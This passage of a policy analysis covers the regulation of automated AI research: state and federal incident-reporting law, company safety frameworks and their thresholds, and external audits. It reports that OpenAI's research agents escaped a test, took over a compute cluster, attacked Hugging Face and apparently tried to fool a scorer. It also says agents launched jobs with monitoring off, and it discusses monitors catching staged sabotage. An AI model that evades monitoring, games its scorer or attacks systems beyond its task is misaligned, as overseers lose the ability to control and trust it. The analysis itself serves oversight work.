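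One recommendation is for a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and six weeks of internal use could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

The report describes the company's safeguards and the remaining risks, and argues that the model is safe to use. It can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. The guide suggests indicators for three risk factors under each of two sources of danger, one of which is insiders. It recommends sending the indicators on insiders to regulators confidentially.

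The table shows what such a report might say about an invented model.

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Use | Since March, 5,000 agents have written and tested training code |
| Dangerous abilities | In tests, the model broke into 3 of 10 well-defended computer systems |
| Permissions | Agents can read all research code and start small training runs, but can't reach the internet |
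| Safeguards | A monitor checks every action, and caught 46 of 50 staged sabotage attempts |
| Remaining risk | All four attempts that it missed involved code for safety tests |
| Argument for safety | People now review every change to that code, and no agent can approve its own work |
| Confidential section | Twelve employees can turn off the monitor, and any two of them can do it together |

A summary stating only that the monitor caught 92% of sabotage attempts would omit the most important fact, that every miss involved the same kind of code. A regulator who knew this could ask whether enough people were reviewing that code. But the same detail would help an attacker, so a company has a good reason not to publish it. The company also still writes its own report, and the format doesn't stop it from choosing easy tests.

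### Would the laws have covered the Hugging Face attack?

IFP claims that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. This is clearly true for New York, because the RAISE Act wasn't in force. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the July attack fit? |
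|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury | No, because nobody reported a death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because nobody reported harm on anything like that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported a death or injury |
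| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack arguably meets the definition involving deception. The agents took over an OpenAI computing cluster and were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on its own systems or on another company.

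OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment is not deception, and that a scorer measures a model's performance rather than controlling or monitoring the model. The increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, which is one of the dangers SB 53 names, but someone would have to show that this made a disaster with 50 victims or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

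IFP is probably right in practice, although the text of SB 53 is less clear than IFP suggests. A company's lawyers could conclude in good faith that the company had nothing to report.

Even a mandatory report might not have informed the public. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, so a report under SB 53 would have been due to the Office of Emergency Services by August 4. California exempts such reports from its public records law, so the public would have had to wait for the office's first annual report, due by January 1, 2027, which combines incidents and leaves out names. The public learned much sooner from OpenAI's voluntary statement on July 21.

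European rules fit the attack better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which requires an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Kwon and Casper note that this duty can apply even if a company never releases the model. But the model must fall within the scope of the AI Act, and the European Commission couldn't fine anyone until August.

If an internal model doubled the pace of a company's research without deceiving anyone or causing harm, the company would have no incident to report under either state law. The speed-up might appear in a quarterly summary, but only if the company had assessed it as a source of catastrophic risk.

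### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they later split the draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

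The FRONTIER Act would require developers to have frameworks explaining how they decide to use a model internally, and to submit periodic confidential reports on the risks of internal use. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft had allowed 15 days. The bill would also create a public registry of developers and impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). It also provides for outside audits and emergency orders to suspend the use of a model.

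The bill's most important change for internal systems is that it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt (bill text, Office of Rep. Trahan). The July attack would very probably have counted, and a report would have been due around July 23, the day Obernolte introduced the bill.

A broad definition could also produce too many reports. Anthropic's monitor blocked hundreds of agent actions a day in August. A blocked action is probably not a loss of control, but a cautious company might report any agent that briefly ignored an instruction. Serious cases would then be harder to find among the trivial ones. The regulator would need to set a minimum severity for reports.

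The AI Incident Reporting Act, also from June 2026, covers automated research most directly. It would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. In the text from the Office of Rep. Moran, the requirement applies only if the developer also knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

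A developer could dispute whether it meets either condition. At Anthropic, people still direct the research, so the company could say that Claude accelerates it only when prompted. A developer could also admit that its model doubles the speed of research but deny that this endangers anyone. A trigger based on a measured speed-up would be harder to avoid, though METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how imprecise such measurements still are.

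The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public. This could help when a company's own reports are misleading, since employees may know this when a regulator does not. It would help less if nobody at the company understands what its AI agents are doing.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk reports that the bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by 30, to test powerful models before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. President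 Trump's executive order of June 2 also provides for government access to models before release, but only if developers agree, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill could protect the public from a dangerous release, but it would do little about automated research. As MeriTalk describes it, the review comes before release and doesn't cover a model's ability to do AI research. A company could apparently spend the 60 days using the model to build its successor, which would widen the gap between public and internal systems.

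| Bill | Main requirement | Does it reach internal use? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, risk reports, 72-hour incident reports | Yes | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports on dangerous incidents and abilities | Yes, and it names automated AI research | Introduced June 2026; not law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for people who report dangers | Yes, through what employees report | Introduced May 2025; not law |
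| Great American AI Act | Federal safety rules and a limit on state laws | Yes, in the safety rules | Draft, since split into separate bills |
| American AI Security Act | Government tests before release | Apparently not | In committee |

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Should federal law override state law?

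The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws such as those on privacy. Trahan's office told reporters that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Congress had already rejected broader attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill also failed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws that it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District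 of Columbia opposed federal efforts.

Supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act gives developers clear rules and focuses on the largest developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the June draft's supporters. Critics of the draft's limit on state laws included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

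Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's federal transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The line between development and use is the main difficulty for automated research. Research agents work before a model reaches the public, so a state that could regulate only the use of AI would have no power over most of that work. The FRONTIER Act draws the line differently and, according to BillTrack50, would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main tools states have used for internal systems.

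Replacing state laws with a strong federal one might still be a good exchange. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is broader than California's or New York's, and it would apply nationwide. But states would lose room to experiment, including New York's power to add reporting requirements as the technology changes. A federal rule could also partly avoid a patchwork of incident reports without overriding state laws, because both state laws let regulators accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

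Trahan is now moving closer to the critics' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If she does, the bill could become more useful for governing automated research but lose the Republican support that made it likely to pass.

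### A select committee on AI

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for AI safety laws, but says divided government makes the result uncertain. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

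Committee boundaries are another obstacle, and they forced Obernolte and Trahan to split up their draft. In September, Democratic senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a special panel that would work across those boundaries. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Luján wanted it to hold hearings, build expertise and coordinate the existing committees rather than replace them. Luján cited the July attacks but cautioned against assuming that every prediction about AI will come true.

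After the election, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argued for a panel with members from both chambers specifically to address automated AI research. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

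Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule one out. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer hasn't given his view.

The committee's usefulness would depend on powers that nobody has settled. Luján's letter didn't specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction. If it could demand documents, it could obtain some of the evidence that companies now keep private. But unless it could also send its own bills to the floor, any law it recommended would have to pass through the same committees that have been slow to act.

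## What do the companies' own safety frameworks commit them to?

California and New York make large developers publish a safety framework but leave most of its contents to the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a danger and set a capability threshold for it. Beyond that threshold, they mainly promise better monitoring, security and reporting. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also promises to halt development in the most extreme case. Anthropic promises to delay only in circumstances that depend on its rivals.

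### How an if-then commitment works

The companies' frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a set action if a model reaches a stated threshold. Each commitment needs a threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that the company must have in place once the threshold is reached, and someone who decides.

The best-known example of a company acting before a risk was confirmed comes from biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and an earlier version had a similar one. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the earlier threshold, so it released the model with filters for dangerous requests and tighter security around its weights. It had decided in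 advance what to do if it could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold.

Automated research is harder to handle through these frameworks. There is no agreed test for how much AI speeds up research, and some of the safeguards are still being researched. A company also has the most to lose from stopping just when its agents become very useful.

The tests also have to be frequent enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after training. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. If the pace doubled, it would take less than four months.

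Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Six months of progress means a threefold increase at the normal pace and a ninefold increase at double that pace, so each report has to cover more progress just when the risk is growing. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly.

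### Where the thresholds lie

The table gives Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks. RAND's security levels, which two of the companies use, run from 1 to 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
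|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | High: AI helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress; or AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
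| Test | Trends in benchmark scores, evidence from staff, forecasts | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where needed | Regular tests meant to give early warning |
| What follows | Monitoring, security research, alignment tests and outside review; delay in two situations | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until the company has defined adequate safeguards | Security at about RAND's level 3 or 4, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
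| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| What could loosen it | The board can change the policy; a duty to delay can end if Anthropic loses its lead | Leaders can reject the advice, and can relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | The company may not adopt some safeguards unless rivals do |

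OpenAI warned in its first safety framework, in 2023, that a model able to improve itself could bring a burst of progress too fast for people to react to, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Longterm Wiki reports that the 2025 version reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical.

OpenAI's promise to halt is the strongest of the three, but it would take effect very late. Its Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling.

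The High threshold is much lower but hard to test. OpenAI's agents succeed on fewer than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a poor rate for a mid-career engineer. But each researcher now uses almost six agent-workdays a day, and six unreliable assistants might well be as useful as one good one. OpenAI could defend saying either that the threshold has been met or that it hasn't.

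Google DeepMind's threshold relies on the word "substantially", which is even vaguer. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could call a 50% speed-up insubstantial. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's concern that misuse of models that reach the threshold could lead to other powerful models being developed unsafely or spreading widely.

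### What counts as a doubling?

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At the doubled rate, a company's effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, and at s times the normal rate it would grow 9^s times.

| Pace compared with normal (s) | Growth in effective compute in a year |
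|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times |
| 1.5 | 27 times |
| 1.9 | 65 times |
| 2 | 81 times |
| 2.8 | about 470 times |

METR's best estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold is well inside that range.

A doubled pace counts only if it meets further conditions. It must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also look likely if the trend continues.

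Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. With a λ of 0.5 in Chan and colleagues' equation, it would make progress only 1.41 times as fast. Thomas Kwa argues that the productivity gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold, though others at METR dispute this. Even if he is right, the company may not have reached its threshold.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls in October thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

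### How the answer changed from no to yes

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence, including the tests of research skill, was not public.

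The later estimates crept towards the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 times |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company may "imminently" meet the threshold |
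| November 5 | METR's assessment | About 1.9 times |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the judgement is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

thezvi gives the Opus 5.5 figure as an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, so the true figure could be 2. That minimum alone couldn't show that Anthropic was below its threshold. The company needed another reason to think that the true figure was lower than 2, or that AI wasn't responsible for enough of the acceleration to reach the threshold.

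The August figure was closer to the threshold than it looked. Zinner reports that METR used numbers in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. The measurement could easily be off by 25%. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

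One reason was that they also had to judge what had caused the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. By October the evidence for AI's role was stronger. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

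An outsider could still argue that the result is too high or too low. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace is 20% higher than that, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Anthropic's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. The result depends on which models are included as well. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card largely because of newer models that Anthropic had not released.

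The November 10 decision is the hardest to check because it rests partly on forecasts. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects, which is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the prospectus, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models, among other material.

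However, Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have kept arguing that its current models fell short. It made the declaration in a document for investors, where misleading statements carry legal penalties, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish had promised a few days earlier a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

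### What must Anthropic do now?

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or agents. It will run ambitious security research projects, test Claude systematically for misalignment, and report what it finds, subject to outside review. It also promised to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than participants in its public bug-bounty programme.

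Anthropic has finished some of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the last goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. That work concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, so it makes Claude harder for outsiders to misuse but does little to stop a research agent from sabotaging an experiment.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy sets higher standards for the industry as a whole at this threshold. Under those standards, developers should show that even states couldn't steal their models to cause a catastrophe, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to these standards by itself.

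It does commit to delay in some situations once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good |
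| A competitor is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | No |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply | No, but it must make a significant effort to catch up |

The third situation looks closest to the present one. OpenAI is also automating its research, and admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but that doesn't commit it to pausing. Both companies did pause some of their work in 2026.

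It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, since its November 10 decision wasn't based on current models. The duty to delay can apply to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but someone has to decide what counts as imminent. Zinner reports that the company is still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make that kind of decision. They approve the risk reports and the resulting development plans. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's main reason for going ahead is that rivals already create similar risks.

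Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) find in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that senior people still make such go/no-go decisions at the leading companies. But if AI writes the analysis and recommends an answer, an executive may approve it without much scrutiny. The researchers suggest that companies list the decisions that only people may make, and test the decision-makers by mixing deliberately flawed AI proposals in with real ones. If executives approved most of the flawed proposals, their approval would be a weak safeguard.

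### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to promise more. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the company's core commitment as not training or deploying models unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptably low. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied this commitment to one set of safeguards by allowing the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far from the relevant threshold or the safeguards were in place.

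In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed this commitment. It argued, and still argues in the current version, that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

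*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, predicts that some people will be upset. It argues that the old policy was never as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

The main objection to company frameworks is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it faced the situation it was worried about, so nobody learned whether rivals would have followed its example. The public can't rely on a safety commitment in a race if the company will keep it only as long as competitors keep theirs.

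Conditional promises could in principle solve the problem, because each company would stop if the others did, but each company needs evidence of what the others are doing. Suppose two companies both want to slow down, and each has promised to do so once it has strong evidence that the other is being careful. If both keep their safety evidence secret, neither ever has to slow down. Anthropic's redactions make it harder for a rival to confirm that Anthropic is safe.

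The new policy has some merit. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance, and Anthropic now commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. An honest warning could help governments act, but promising to warn of a risk is a much weaker commitment than promising not to create it.

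Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. It rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, then revised the threshold again in April and July. It admits that the idea has been difficult to put into practice.

The July change shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace as ideas became harder to find, but AI tools made up the difference. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because the two forces might continue to cancel out. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but people could still lose control of the research, since AI would be doing much of it.

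A company that promises less also has less to fear from the fines in California and New York for breaking its own framework.

### What outside experts asked for

Clymer, Duan and colleagues describe a two-day workshop at which 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government tried to agree on minimum safeguards. The team, which includes researchers at Chinese institutions such as Fudan and Tsinghua universities, wanted to work out how to apply a 2024 appeal by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

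The workshop agreed on two thresholds. A company reaches the lower one when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which losing the agents would hurt productivity more than losing half the engineers and researchers.

OpenAI's survey of its research staff happens to resemble this test. The median answer, 40% of a team's headcount, suggests that OpenAI was approaching the workshop's lower threshold but had not reached it.

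AI agents would reach the higher threshold if they could, within about a year, improve themselves or other systems enough for those systems to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to make these improvements with only a handful of ordinary technical staff and less than 100 times the compute used to train frontier models. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach this threshold. They also describe both thresholds as communication tools, which don't bind anyone.

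The safeguards should be ready before a company automates AI research. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most recent and detailed plans, so the table compares these safeguards with Anthropic's.

| What the workshop asked for | When | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| People thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and makes them safe | Lower threshold | Complete logs of critical work, which AI analyses |
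| Tools that reliably detect agents misusing large amounts of compute | Lower threshold | The same logs, searched for suspicious behaviour |
| Rapid warnings to the home government about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research | Higher threshold | Public analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal model |
| Security that stops AI systems, insiders and very well-resourced attackers from stealing critical software | Higher threshold | Ambitious security research; the full standard is a recommendation to the industry |

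The biggest gap is that logs record what agents did in an experiment but don't ensure that anyone understands it. Clymer and colleagues warn against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. That review may catch mistakes, but it would provide little assurance if Claude were misaligned.

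Anthropic's plan for handling misuse of compute is close to what the workshop wanted, but the tools have to work even against agents that try to evade them. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring turned off, and that Anthropic acknowledges simple ways to disable its monitoring.

Thirty days is also a long time when progress is accelerating steeply. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the end, so a model could be four times as good by the time the public read about it. Anthropic promises to do security research, but the workshop asked for results. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company would have to start well before it reaches either threshold.

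### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them.

Under an ordinary if-then commitment, work continues until someone shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof, so work stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Anthropic's long argument over whether its acceleration was 1.97 or 2 would then matter much less, because the company would need a good argument for safety at either figure.

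Anthropic's August risk report already has much of this form. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. To use invented numbers, if there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail when it is, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%.

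The 40% failure rate is the weak point in this estimate. A company may have measured it by testing its monitors with ordinary models told to misbehave, but a severely misaligned model might be much better at evading the monitors. If the safeguards failed 90% of the time against such a model, the risk would be 1.8%, more than twice as high. A good safety case has to explain why the test results would still hold for a severely misaligned model.

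A case made before training is also difficult to make because the model doesn't exist yet. The company has to predict its behaviour from smaller or earlier models, or pause training at intervals to test it. Such predictions are least reliable when progress is speeding up. But a case made only before release would come too late for automated research, because the model could already have spent months working on its successor.

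Somebody also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry now rely on such arguments rather than fixed lists of safeguards, but the company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make the case and whether they have succeeded.

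## Who outside the companies could check their claims?

Almost everything the public knows about automated research comes from the companies that do it. METR's November report on Anthropic is the main exception, but METR could write it only because Anthropic granted access. A company that expected an embarrassing result could have refused.

The main alternatives to trusting the companies are periodic audits by private organisations, auditors stationed inside the companies, and testing by a government body. They differ in who appoints the checker, what it can see, who receives its findings, and whether anyone can use those findings to stop a model.

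### Periodic audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private audits. An auditor would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits. But the paper openly describes how much an audit can miss.

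At present companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Under the plan, the company would open confidential records to the auditor and could correct factual errors in the draft report, but not change its conclusions. The full report would go to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's assurance that it was fair. The auditor couldn't stop a model, so an unfavorable report would have an effect only if others acted on it, such as a regulator, an insurer or a hospital deciding whether to buy the product.

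Audits would come in four levels. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Other systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of compute use and decisions, staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
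| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring data | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus unannounced inspections and tests for tampered hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

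Level 1 is a poor fit for automated research because it covers one system, usually a product, and gives little information about what the company runs internally. An auditor could correctly report that a chatbot refuses to help with hacking while the company's research agents use a different version of the model with far wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". An audit can also become out of date if the company later changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

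They therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when something important changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine each major training run or incident as it came up, and use automated monitoring for the fastest changes. This is sensible, but it would keep the auditor almost constantly involved with the company.

### Auditors who stay

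An embedded auditor works inside the company and sees decisions while people are still making them. Suppose a company plans to let its agents start large training runs without approval. An auditor who visits once a year might learn of the change ten months later. An embedded auditor could read the request, ask how often the monitor had caught sabotage staged as a test, and report a bad answer before the agents got the new permission.

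Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider this for some AI companies. They give two American regulators as models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules give the inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the plant from warning its staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report to the NRC, which can order a reactor to shut down. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years to stop them from growing too close to the people they watch.

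Bank examiners work in a similar way. The Comptroller keeps teams at the largest banks all year to read internal reports and question managers. Their findings stay confidential, but the agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. ARI wants a standing team for each leading AI developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The team would check whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. ARI would let accredited private firms help check compliance if a healthy market for them develops, but would never delegate the assessment of the framework itself.

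In both precedents, a regulator appoints the inspectors, the law guarantees their access, and their agency can act on what they find. An evaluator invited by a company may see just as much, but has none of these protections.

### Do the researchers still understand the work?

An embedded auditor could confirm that a person approved every experiment and still not know whether that person understood any of them. Bodkin and colleagues designed the comprehension audit to find out. It has six stages:

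1. The auditors learn how the company's systems and research process work.
2. They follow the research as it happens, watching code changes, experiments and upcoming releases.
3. They choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way the company trains its models. Some choices are random and others follow signs of trouble.
4. They study the records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, question the people responsible and grade their understanding.
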